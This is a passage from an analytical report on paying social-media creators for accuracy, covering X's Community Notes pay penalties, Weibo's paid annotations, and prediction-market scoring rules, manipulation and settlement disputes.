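The Original Content Rewards programme keeps the 2023 rule. X treats undisclosed AI videos of armed conflicts more harshly, suspending creators from all pay for 90 days, as described earlier. X first applied this penalty to its old revenue-sharing scheme and carried it over to the new one. It relies on Community Notes to enforce the rule, according to *X Enhances Content Policies with 90-Day Revenue Bans on AI Combat Footage* (Miller, 2026).

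### Can X take back money it has already paid?

X doesn't explain on its help page what happens if a note appears on a post after the creator has been paid. Under the old scheme's terms, published in Danish as *Vilkår for indtægtsdeling for skabere* (2025), X could withhold, suspend, recover or offset payments if it believed that a creator had broken its rules, and could take the money from the creator's past or future accounts. But these powers required a breach, and the clauses on payment and termination don't mention posts that only receive a note. The new programme has its own terms, so X's powers may have changed.

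Appeals concern accounts more than posts. Under the old terms, X emailed creators who broke its rules and paused their pay. Creators could reply with evidence, and if X found the evidence insufficient, it permanently ended their participation. X could owe a creator at most $100 or its last six months of payments to them, whichever was larger.

In the new programme, creators can still appeal against suspension or removal, but X's help page describes no appeal for a single post that loses its pay because of a note. The creator's main hope is that raters change their verdict before X locks it.

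Other large platforms don't link pay to user corrections in this way. Meta's notes carry no penalty. YouTube removes videos that break its Community Guidelines rather than leaving them up unpaid. It also judges whole channels, and a channel removed from the payment programme can appeal within 21 days or reapply after 90, according to YouTube's *My channel is approved to monetize FAQs*.

### A 7% chance of losing $25

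Under its rule, X takes only the payment for the corrected post, so the deterrence condition applies with no reserve. In the running example, X would have to catch 99.6% of fabricated posts to make them unprofitable. The previous section's best estimate is that 7% of false posts and 1.6% of true ones get a displayed note.

| | Accurate post | Fabricated post |
|---|---|---|
| Profit under plain engagement pay | −$15.00 | +$24.90 |
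| Average profit when a note cancels the payment | −$15.40 | +$23.15 |

The rule cuts the fabricator's lead from $39.90 to $38.55. A fabricator could make up the lost income by publishing about 8% more posts, at ten cents each.

The delay before a note appears matters much less than the share of fabricated posts that get one. X closed its old scheme on 7 September 2026 and expected to make the last payment around 11 September. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025) report in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* that about 90% of displayed notes appear within three days of the post. If X keeps a four-day gap, most notes will appear before it pays, even for posts from the last day of the period. Even if the slowest tenth of notes all came too late, the share of fabricated posts losing their pay would fall only from 7% to 6.3%, which is worth less than 18 cents a post to the fabricator.

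A 90-day suspension has a much larger effect, provided the creator can't come back under another name. With 7% of false posts caught, a fabricated post that earns $25 becomes unprofitable on average if the creator risks losing another $331. A suspension covers six to seven fortnightly paydays, so anyone who earns more than about $52 a fortnight would lose at least that much. The war video rule could therefore deter many established creators, if notes catch undisclosed AI videos as often as they catch other false posts.

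The rule would be weaker against a single post that earns a lot. If a fake war video could earn $2,500, the rule would deter only creators who normally make more than about $5,200 a fortnight. A creator who posts a written lie about the same battle risks losing only the payment for that post.

Suspending creators for every displayed note would punish too many honest people. A careful writer with 40 posts a fortnight, each with a 1.6% chance of a note, has a 47% chance of receiving at least one. If a reviewer had to confirm each note first, and wrongly upheld 5% of notes on accurate posts, the chance of an undeserved suspension would fall to about 3% a fortnight. The 1.6% comes from posts that people had already questioned, so ordinary posts would probably receive notes less often. X can penalize war videos harshly because it only has to establish whether AI made the video and whether the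 creator disclosed it.

### What a note does to the post

Notes also reduce a post's reach, which could lower engagement pay even without a special rule. The effect is small, because readers share a corrected post much less but still see it.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. Contributors had proposed notes on all of them, but only 6,757 had a note displayed. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted combination of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that views, likes, replies and reposts followed the same path until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference over the next 48 hours. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no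 effect in that hour.

| Measure | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

X pays for views, which fell the least. The average corrected post had 2.73 million views and would have had 2.89 million without the note. At the running example's rate, the lost views would have earned the author about $40, while cancelling the payment costs the author $683. Almost all of the financial penalty therefore comes from the pay rule.

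Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found a larger drop in reposts in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. They compared posts with displayed notes to similar posts without them, using 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, and estimated that a note cut later reposts by 62%. The figure in the published version is 61.2%, according to JLU Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*. The effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first two months to about 70% by the end. It was weaker for the accounts most likely to be earning money, which are those of verified authors (59%, compared with 74% for unverified ones) and those with many followers.

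These figures describe posts that received notes, and the effect is harder to see across the whole platform. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) mentions a later analysis, by some of the same researchers, that found no effect of Community Notes on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be true if notes reach few posts and reach them late.

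Authors also delete corrected posts more often. In the 2024 study by Chuai and colleagues, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of posts whose notes stayed hidden. Another study, by researchers at three American universities, found a 32% increase, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) attributes such retractions to reputational pressure.

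A pay rule should make creators more willing to delete posts that no longer earn anything, since they lose no income by doing so. But if creators can keep the money after deleting a post, they can remove a false one just before a note appears. The platform can prevent this by cancelling the payment for any deleted post. It should not take the reserve as well, because that would give creators a reason to keep a false post online and hope that nobody checks.

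### What a note does to the author

The pay rule is meant to change what creators publish next, but the evidence on whether corrections do this is discouraging. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after 57,935 events. In half of the events a note appeared under a post, and in the other half a proposed note on a similar post stayed hidden. The accounts published 11.9 million original posts during the tracked weeks.

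After their first displayed note, authors posted about as often as before (an estimated change of −0.1%, with a margin of error from −2.7% to +2.6%). Later corrections didn't change this, even for authors who already had five or more. The number of misleading posts rose by a statistically insignificant 3.8%, and their share of all posts barely changed.

The results differed for the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had been the most misleading. They published 10.2% more after a correction, or about two and a half extra posts a week by a second method. Their misleading posts increased by 8.3%, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The increase was clearest in posts that were neither political nor abusive. These accounts may have moved to subjects that attract fewer notes, or they may simply have posted more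 of their usual material.

An AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified posts as misleading or not. In a test on claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, it labelled 92% of the false or mostly false claims misleading, but also about half of the true or mostly true ones. With so many errors, this measure could miss a modest improvement in accuracy. The errors don't affect the count of posts, which also did not fall.

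Corrections don't seem to drive followers away either. Bobek and Pröllochs tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts published between March and August 2024, from a week before each post to two weeks after. Authors who received a displayed note did not lose meaningfully more followers than authors who had not received one. The researchers excluded accounts with fewer than 500 followers and the few with more than ten notes, so the result may not hold for the worst repeat offenders. Borenstein and colleagues cite a study in which followers and engagement rose after a note.

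This weakens the hope, raised in the first section, that engagement pay might reward accuracy indirectly because readers leave creators who mislead them. In the 2026 study, authors' later posts drew fewer reposts and replies in the first week after a correction, which is a faint sign of such a penalty. A note could reduce a creator's income that week, but the creator keeps the audience that later income depends on.

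Only 36% of corrected accounts had more than one displayed note, but they received 76% of all corrections. A quarter of corrected authors received another note within 90 days of their first. X's rule applies the same penalty to a tenth corrected post as to a first, so the people behind most corrections never face a larger one.

### What these studies can tell us about the pay rule

None of this research was designed to test the pay rule. Slaughter and colleagues stopped collecting posts in June 2023, a month before X began sharing revenue, so revenue sharing can't explain their results. The other two studies of spread and later posting use corrections from October 2022 to June 2024. That period covers about nine months without revenue sharing, almost four months in which corrected posts still earned money, and seven months under the pay rule.

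In the 2026 study, the average correction came 413 days after the roll-out of Community Notes on 6 October 2022, which was a little under a month after Musk's announcement. Chuai and colleagues checked whether authors' responses changed with the date of the correction and found no clear trend. This check would probably detect a gradual change, but it is a poor test for a sudden one at the end of October 2023.

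The comparison between authors has a deeper limitation. If the pay rule made every paid creator a little more careful, even those who never received a note, authors with displayed notes and authors with hidden ones would both improve, and the difference between them would stay at zero. The study can only detect what an author does after losing the money from a particular post, compared with an author who kept it.

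Comparing verified and unverified accounts gives a rough test of that narrower effect. X's paid creators had to subscribe to Premium, which comes with a verified badge, so unverified accounts generally had no pay to lose. If losing pay made creators post less, verified authors should have cut back more than unverified ones. There is no clear evidence that they did. After a correction, verified accounts posted 0.5% more and unverified accounts 1.1% more, and neither change was statistically significant.

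The test could easily miss a real effect, because most verified accounts may never have earned anything. The old scheme required 5 million impressions in three months as well as a subscription. If one verified account in ten was being paid, and each of those posted 20% less after losing money, the verified group would post only about 2% less. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between accounts, the estimate for verified authors ranged from 9.8% below the unverified ones to 4.8% above them, which is consistent with a 2% drop.

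The comparison also measures only the number of posts, and a creator who feared losing money might publish just as many but check them better. It leaves out accounts that X had suspended or that their owners had deleted, which may include the people who reacted most strongly. The lack of a difference makes a large effect on posting across all verified accounts unlikely, but a substantial effect on the minority who were paid is still possible.

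The small expected penalty is a better reason to doubt the rule than these results are. A creator who loses $25 on 7% of false posts has little reason to change, and the studies found little change. To make withholding work, a platform would have to add a penalty that grows with repeated corrections and have a reviewer confirm the note before imposing it. It would also need notes on many more false posts, which Weibo has tried to achieve by paying for them.

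### Weibo pays for corrections

Weibo users can submit a correction or missing context, called an annotation, for someone else's post. Weibo's own reviewers check each annotation's accuracy and relevance, whereas X leaves the decision to raters. An approved annotation may then appear under the post. When Weibo announced payments in May 2025, it reported that 12 million accounts had access to the feature but that it received only about 200 annotations a day.

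The payments began on 7 May 2025. According to the announcement, which Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, translate in full, the rules are:

- An approved annotation earns 5 to 50 yuan, or about $0.70 to $7. The amount depends on how misleading the post is, how far it has spread, and how quick and useful the annotation is.
- Only the first approved annotation on a post earns anything.
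- Each account can earn money from three annotations a day.
- If the post has earned advertising revenue and harmed the platform, Weibo gives all of that revenue to the person who corrected it.
- The post's author can appeal, and the annotator sees the payment the following day.

The flat payments cost little. If all 200 daily annotations had earned the maximum, Weibo would have paid 10,000 yuan a day, or about $1,400.

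### More than twice as many annotations

Lin and colleagues collected 42,853 annotations that 9,917 accounts published between August 2023 and July 2026. To estimate the effect of the payments, they compared the 90 days before 7 May 2025 with the 90 days after. They fitted a statistical model to the trend and weekly pattern of the first period, then extended it into the second to estimate what would have happened without payments. They used a small AI model to score each annotation from 1 to 5 on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and took the average of the five scores as the measure of quality.

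| Daily figure | Before | After | Expected without payments | Gap (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People writing annotations | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +71% (+35% to +118%) |
| First-time writers | 6.2 | 16.7 | 10.0 | +68% (+21% to +143%) |
| Annotations | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +139.5% (+84.5% to +220.4%) |
| Quality, 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 (−0.24 to +0.24) |
| Displayed annotations | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −16.5% (−38% to +19%) |

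Small payments more than doubled the supply of corrections, and the new ones were about as good as expected. Participation rose most soon after the launch, and the increase faded later in the 90 days. But the payments brought no clear increase in the number of corrections shown to readers, and the share shown fell from about 14% to 7%.

The finding that fewer annotations were displayed than expected depends heavily on the model's projection. Displayed annotations more than doubled, from 2.3 to 5.5 a day, and fell short only because the model assumed that an earlier rise would continue and take them to 6.6. The same assumption makes the increase in annotations look smaller than the raw increase, which was more than fourfold. Likes, comments and reposts per annotation were also well below the projection, but that projection included a steep rise that may never have happened.

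The researchers could also see only what was still online when they collected the data. For 35% of annotations, the original post was no longer accessible. If some users deleted their posts because of an annotation, the count of displayed annotations would miss those successful corrections. The sample may also be unrepresentative because it consists of posts that carried the feature's hashtag or similar markers. It averaged 17 annotations a day before the payments, less than a tenth of the number Weibo reported. If the publicity encouraged people to use the hashtag, some of the increase would reflect more labelling rather than more annotations.

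The study has no comparison platform, and Weibo's payment records aren't public. Nobody outside the company can tell how often it redirected advertising revenue, or whether creators who wrote misleading posts changed their behaviour as a result.

### Rewards that favour easy corrections

Paying for all corrections within the same price range favors those that take little work. One of the 15 contributors whom Lin and colleagues interviewed estimated that an annotation took at least three to five times as long as an ordinary post. Some needed far more work because official sources contradicted each other. Of the annotations whose status the researchers could determine, 12.6% were on display. If that is roughly the chance of approval, a submission earns between 0.6 and 6 yuan on average, however long it takes. A contributor interested in the money would look for posts that a quick search can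 disprove and skip the claim about the minister's reforms and waiting lists.

Paying only for the first approved annotation also rewards speed over care. This rule saves Weibo from paying several people for the same correction, but someone who spends an hour on a thorough annotation can lose the fee to someone who spends five minutes. Users complained in public discussions about copied annotations and low-effort ones that seemed to have an advantage.

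Redirecting a false post's advertising revenue to the corrector is a better way to set the payment, because the revenue grows with the post's audience. In the running example, half an hour of checking costs $10. Weibo's maximum fee of $7 wouldn't cover that even if approval were certain. A $25 payment would be worthwhile for someone with at least a 40% chance of approval, and a $2,500 payment for someone with a chance of one in 250. Correctors would then concentrate on the posts that earn the most, where audits also deter best.

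Giving all the revenue to the corrector, however, lets a fabricator collect it. The author of a false post can use a second account to correct it once the views have come in, and is best placed to be first because they already know what is wrong with it. The $25 then returns to the same person, possibly with Weibo's fee on top. If the corrector received only 40% of the revenue, the fabricator would lose $15 of the $25. If the platform also took and kept the $225 reserve, a fabricator with a reasonable chance of escaping notice would do better to leave the post uncorrected.

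A lower share weakens the reward for everyone else. At 40%, the corrector of a $25 post gets $10 and breaks even only if approval is certain. A platform could accept this for small posts and rely on random audits to check them. The corrector of a $2,500 post would still get $1,000, which is plenty.

### Disputes over review

After Weibo began paying for approved annotations, people argued more about how it approved them. Lin and colleagues sorted public discussions of the feature by main subject. The share about fairness and transparency rose from 7% before the payments to 19% afterwards, though this comparison rests on fewer than 300 posts. Users described similar annotations that received different decisions and approved ones that Weibo later reconsidered. Some suspected that reviewers favoured particular accounts or topics. The evidence doesn't establish bias, but Weibo explained its decisions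 so little that contributors had to guess at the reasons.

The interviews support this. One contributor compared submitting an annotation to "buying a lottery ticket". Another saw some submissions approved in four or five minutes while others waited much longer. A third had no list of past submissions. The contributor with access to dedicated customer support learned why an annotation had failed and chose different posts afterwards, which suggests that a short explanation can improve later work. Explanations would also matter to risk-averse contributors, who are the first to leave when pay seems random.

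If a platform paid for corrections under X's system, volunteers would have to rate all the extra notes. If notes increased by 139.5% and the number of ratings stayed the same, each note would receive 42% as many. A note that would have had 20 ratings would have eight, fewer than the ten that X's algorithm effectively requires. Paying writers could then reduce the number of notes displayed to readers. Paying the raters too would bring back the difficulties of paying peer judges.

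The extra notes would be more useful as a trigger for audits, as in the previous section. The platform should pay the writer only after the reviewer confirms the note, and budget for reviewers before it announces the reward. In the Weibo sample, annotations rose from 17 to 77 a day after payments began. If each review costs $10, that increase would raise the daily cost of review from $170 to $770, which would be more than the fees paid to writers.

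### Harassment

Visible corrections attract hostility, and Weibo's correctors publish under their own accounts. One contributor described thousands of abusive comments after refusing requests to remove an annotation. Another had seen groups of accounts post nearly identical messages demanding that Weibo punish someone from the opposing camp. On average, 9% of comments on the least noticed annotations were toxic, compared with 63% on the most noticed.

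Some users also described repeated annotations as a "weapon" against rival groups, and others feared that rewards would encourage repetitive or misleading annotations. Weibo limits how much one account can earn by paying for at most three annotations a day, and it can withdraw the feature from people who abuse it, but neither measure stops a group from dividing the work among its members.

Redirecting revenue would probably intensify these conflicts, because an annotator would be taking a named person's income. A platform can reduce the danger by hiding the annotator's identity from the author. Community Notes contributors already write anonymously, as Borenstein and colleagues point out, and a platform can verify and pay an account without showing readers whose it is. But anonymity would remove the public recognition that motivates some of Weibo's contributors and make self-correction harder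 for outsiders to spot. The platform would have to look for linked accounts itself, using the identity and payment details it already holds.

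## Use prediction markets to judge claims or pay creators

Weibo's reviewers decide which corrections are right, and its contributors complained that they had to guess how the reviewers decide. A prediction market leaves the judging to people with money at stake. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on the minister resigning before Friday costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to make ten cents by buying it, and someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make ten cents by selling it. Trading moves the price until few people think it is wrong by enough to bet on, so readers can treat 60 cents as a probability of roughly 60%. The match is rough because people who bet more move the price more, and they don't always know more.

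### Paying people to move the price

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known prediction markets, match buyers with sellers. A question that interests few people may then have no useful price. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a sponsor should take the other side of every trade, at prices set by a formula. Under his logarithmic market scoring rule, each trader changes the market's probability and receives, once the answer is known:

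b × log(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. With b = $100, a trader who moves a claim from 50% to 80% earns $47.0 if it is true and loses $91.6 if it is false. The table shows three traders in turn.

| Trade | If the claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| First trader moves it from 50% to 80% | +$47.0 | −$91.6 |
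| Second trader moves it from 80% to 60% | −$28.8 | +$69.3 |
| Third trader moves it from 60% to 75% | +$22.3 | −$47.0 |
| All three together | +$40.5 | −$69.3 |

The steps in between cancel out, so the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last probabilities. The sponsor pays the most when the market starts at 50% and ends at 100% on the right answer, which costs 100 × log 2, or $69.3. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the general limit as b log n for a question with n possible answers.

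Traders can also think of this as buying contracts. The first trader pays $91.6 for 138.6 contracts, which are worth $138.6 if the claim is true. The sponsor sets the price with a cost function, restated in *LOPMM* (2026). If q₁ and q₀ are the numbers of contracts sold on "true" and "false", traders have paid in total:

C = b log(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)), less its value at the start

The rule encourages honesty for the same reason as the logarithmic score described earlier. A trader who thinks the probability is 80% expects to earn $19.3 by moving the price to 80%, but $14.8 by moving it to 90%.

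A larger b pays more for information but increases the sponsor's possible loss. In the running example, an accurate post takes $40 of research. If that research moves someone from 50% to 90% sure, b has to be about $109 to cover it, and the sponsor could lose up to $75. A smaller b reduces that loss but lets anyone move the price with little money. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen, 2012) proves that no other formula avoids this trade-off. For a given worst-case loss, a market maker can make prices harder to move near 50% or near the extremes, but not everywhere.

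### Let creators trade on their own claims

A creator who finds out that a minister is about to resign could buy contracts that pay out on the resignation, publish the evidence and profit when the price rises. Unlike a stake on one's own post, this trade pays nothing for repeating what everybody already believes.

The creator needs money to do this, because moving the price from 50% to 90% with b = $100 earns $58.8 if the creator is right and loses $160.9 if not. The $225 reserve would cover one such loss. A second reporter who reads the same documents a day later would earn nothing, because the price already reflects them.

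Trading also does nothing to deter fabricated posts, because a fabricator can ignore the market and still make a $24.90 profit from engagement pay. Markets can add to an accurate creator's income, but the platform would still need audits and penalties for everyone else.

### Score posts against the market

A platform could instead keep creators out of the market and use its prices as a yardstick. Let f be the price when the creator posts, r the probability that the creator states, and m the price some time later. The platform pays:

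scale × [(m − f)² − (m − r)²]

Suppose the market price is 40% when a creator says 60%, and a week later it has reached 70%. At the $125 scale used earlier, the creator earns 125 × (0.09 − 0.01) = $10. If the later price is a fair forecast, this pays the same on average as waiting for the event, and the payments vary less. Creators can also be paid every two weeks even when the event is a year away.

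The weakness is that the creator can influence m. Suppose 40% is the right price, and a creator who has posted "60%" pushes the market up to 60%. With b = $100, holding those contracts until the event costs $8.11 on average. At a scale of $125, the push turns a $5 loss on the post into a $5 gain. That $10 improvement exceeds the cost, so the push is worthwhile for anyone who has already posted "60%". Posting a dishonest "60%" and then pushing the price loses money at that scale, because the post gains only $5. At $250, the scale needed to cover the full cost of an accurate post, the gain is $10, so posting dishonestly and then pushing the price is profitable. A creator who sells the contracts after payday, before anybody else has traded, gets all the money back and profits at either scale.

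Scoring against the final outcome avoids this, but the platform has to wait for that outcome. It can also average the price over several days, so that if someone pushes the price, other traders have time to correct it before it counts.

### Let the market settle itself

Neither method works for the claim that the minister's reforms lengthened waiting lists, because no event will ever settle the contract. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its own last forecast in place of the truth, and they mention misinformation as a possible use. It works like this:

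1. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own once.
2. After each forecast the market closes with a small probability, α, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last k people receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns what Hanson's rule would pay, averaged over the final forecast.

Suppose someone moves a claim's forecast from 50% to 80%. If the final forecast is 90%, they earn 0.9 × $47.0 − 0.1 × $91.6 = $33.1. If the final forecast is 30%, they lose $50.

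An honest forecaster does well because later people see the forecast and add what they know, and the honest forecaster expects the final forecast to equal their own on average. Someone might still exaggerate to pull later forecasts in the same direction. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this temptation disappears if enough people with fresh information forecast afterwards, which is why the last k don't count. If everybody repeats the previous forecast, they all earn zero, which is less than they would earn by forecasting honestly.

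The platform sets α at 1/25 to score 20 people on average with k = 5. Each forecaster then has an 18% chance of being among the last five and getting the flat fee. If the forecasts end at 90% and reading the post takes $2 worth of each person's time, b must be about $109 to cover the time of 20 readers. With five flat fees of $2, judging one post costs around $50, five times the cost of the half-hour audit.

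The proof assumes that forecasters start with the same beliefs and that, given the truth, one person's information is unrelated to another's. The second assumption fails if forecasters use the same chatbot. If the first person enters the chatbot's estimate of 90%, and everyone after them asks the same chatbot and leaves the estimate unchanged, the first person earns $36.8 whether or not the chatbot is right.

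*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls "self-resolving market" a misnomer for sequential peer prediction, and warns that such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. It also discusses the closest thing to a field test, a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organisers eventually settled on final prices because the replications took too long. That market provides little evidence about self-settling markets, since its traders had expected real results. Srinivasan and colleagues name experiments with people as the most important next step. They also suggest a safer version, in which the organiser places k trusted people at the end of the market. On a platform, those people would be reviewers, so the market would become an expensive audit.

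The next table compares the three uses, with b at $100 for the first two and $109 for the third.

| | Creators trade | Platform scores posts against prices | Market settles itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few traders | A small bet moves the price | A small bet changes a creator's pay | Too few independent opinions |
| Greatest cost per question | $69 | $69 plus creators' pay | $76 plus flat fees |
| Delay | Until the event, or until the creator sells | Days | Hours, if 25 people are available |
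| Claims that never resolve | No | No | Yes, in theory |

Opening a market for every post would be too expensive. For the fabricator's 300 daily posts, it could cost almost $21,000 a day. A platform would do better to open a few markets on questions that many creators discuss, and attach posts to those markets.

### How accurate the prices are

The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from the 2024 US election. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) used data that Kalshi supplied to score daily forecasts in the final month. Their version of the Brier score gives 0 to a perfect forecast and 0.25 to a constant 50% forecast.

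| Forecaster | Score for the national race |
|---|---|
| Four markets without betting limits, including Kalshi | 0.166 to 0.185 |
| PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 a contract | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin, based on polls | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*, based on polls | 0.252 |

Kalshi also beat the poll-based models that published state forecasts in all seven battleground states, and it beat two of them across 19 Senate races. But the national result is one event. Markets gave Donald Trump a chance of winning 5 to 10 points higher than the leading models did, and he won. If Kamala Harris had won, the same prices would have scored worse than those models. The state races add less evidence than their number suggests, because polling errors tend to go in the same direction across states.

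Kalshi's prices did poorly where few people traded. On 24 House districts with less than $250,000 of trading in total, Kalshi scored 0.241, worse than FiveThirtyEight's 0.192. Even those markets averaged about $10,000 a contract, far more than a market on one creator's claim would attract.

Crane and Strumpf trace the accuracy to a small group of professionals. Traders with more than 100 trades made up 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and earned the lowest returns. A creator's followers would mostly resemble these one-time traders, so encouraging them to bet would tend to move their money to professionals.

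Prices can also be predictably wrong. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. If events priced at 70% happened 80% of the time, a creator could forecast 80% each time and earn an average of $1.25 a post at the $125 scale without doing any research. A platform that scores posts against outcomes should therefore first correct the starting price for known errors.

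### Fake trades and deliberate pushes

Some prediction market activity is fake, which can make a market look more trustworthy than it is. In a wash trade, accounts controlled by one person or by people working together buy and sell to each other without taking a real position. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each Polymarket account a score based on how often it closed its positions before the event, then repeatedly adjusted that score towards the scores of the accounts it traded with. Genuine traders also close positions early, but wash traders trade mostly with one another, so their scores stay high.

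This method flagged nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025, including 45% of sports volume, 17% of election volume and 3% of cryptocurrency volume. The overall share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% that October. These are estimates, since nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) used the same method and flagged 13.8% of traded shares in the markets it studied. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median of 0.97% across 600 markets, but this is a lower bound because its test catches only accounts that trade with themselves or immediately reverse a trade.

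When Sirolly and colleagues wrote about Polymarket, it charged no fees and didn't check identities, and many users hoped that heavy trading would earn them a share of a future cryptocurrency. A platform that opens a market should therefore not treat trading volume as a sign of reliability or reward creators for it. Wash trading at least earns no direct profit under Hanson's rule, because moving a price from 50% to 80% and back earns zero.

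Wash trades need not change the price, but other trades are meant to. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested the effect of such trades on 817 markets at Manifold, where people bet with a currency they could then convert into charitable donations. They randomly chose which prices to push up by five points, which to push down by five and which to leave alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at ten points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

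Each price push cost at most the equivalent of a $2 donation. The average market had 27 traders, roughly the size a market on one creator's claim might reach. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders or more activity, and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders another forecast to compare.

Traders can also manipulate the event they are betting on. Since February 2026, Polymarket has offered contracts on whether Bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that large Bitcoin orders arrived on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds, and that the price partly reversed just afterwards. In the periods they classified as manipulated, outcomes that the market had rated at least 90% likely failed to happen 34% of the time when late orders pushed the price against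 them, compared with 1% normally. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in those periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues inferred who the manipulators were from their profits and could not observe intent.

From 14 August, Polymarket instead settled the contracts on the average price over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push now moves the result only a sixth as much. The accounts that fitted the pattern made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The same reasoning supports scoring creators against an average of several days' prices.

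### Who decides what happened

Most contracts can't settle on an average price, because someone has to read the rules and decide whether the event occurred. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed results, and those with more tokens have more votes. In June 2026 a $345 million market on peace with Iran got stuck in such a dispute. The contract required a "permanent" agreement, and the two sides had reached an interim one, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*. Two months earlier, more than $170 million of bets on a ceasefire had also ended in a dispute. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported that new anonymous accounts had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on Iran, which raised suspicions of inside information.

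A vote weighted by wealth is a poor model for judging posts because token holders who also hold the contract can vote for their own payout, and nothing discounts one-sided support as X's bridging algorithm does. Disagreements over wording, such as one over a single word in a contract about a war, would be far more common in contracts about whether a minister's reforms "worked".

Sometimes the contract depends on one named source, and then bettors have a reason to influence the source. Two cases are well documented.

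In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter at the *Times of Israel*, wrote that an Iranian missile had hit Israel. A Polymarket contract counted a missile strike as "yes" and falling fragments of an intercepted missile as "no". Fabian said in an interview that people who had bet "no" demanded that he change the report to say fragments (KWIT, 2026). Some threatened him, and at least one offered him a share of the profits, with millions of dollars potentially depending on his post (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fabian kept his wording and went to the police. He later said that whenever he reports something, he now wonders whether people are betting on it (Techdirt, 2026).

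The other case concerns the war in Ukraine, on which Polymarket had nearly 100 open bets with almost $100 million at stake by mid-November 2025, according to Meduza (2025). Polymarket settled bets on territory using a map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. On 15 November somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media found that the edit appeared just before a bet on the town's capture settled and vanished afterwards. Some bettors stood to make up to $33,000 on a $100 bet, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

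After the edit came to light, the think tank disowned it and removed the employee. The timing strongly suggests the edit was linked to the bet, but the institute hasn't explained the motive. It says it now puts a note on the map while staff are making changes and another when the day's version is final. A contract that settled only on the final version would have been harder to exploit.

Both cases matter for creators' pay because reviewers who audit posts would rely on the same kinds of source. A $25 payment gives nobody much reason to threaten a journalist, but once a platform attaches a large public market to a claim, traders have a reason to bribe the journalist, the mapmaker or the reviewer.

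### What market companies pay creators for

Prediction market companies already pay creators, but for promotion rather than accuracy. X named Polymarket its official prediction market partner in June 2025, so it would be correcting misleading posts about its own business partner.

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* found that Polymarket had paid at least ten creators for videos of fake winning bets. The creators had made more than 1,100 videos showing $1.9 million in fictitious bets, according to Clubic's *Polymarket aurait payé des influenceurs pour afficher de faux gains* (2026). The scheme used dummy websites that imitated real trading, as TechSpot's *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets* describes. Polymarket opened an investigation after the report, according to CBS News' *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing*. The *Journal*'s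 publisher has a deal with Polymarket, as Techdirt's *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (2026) points out.

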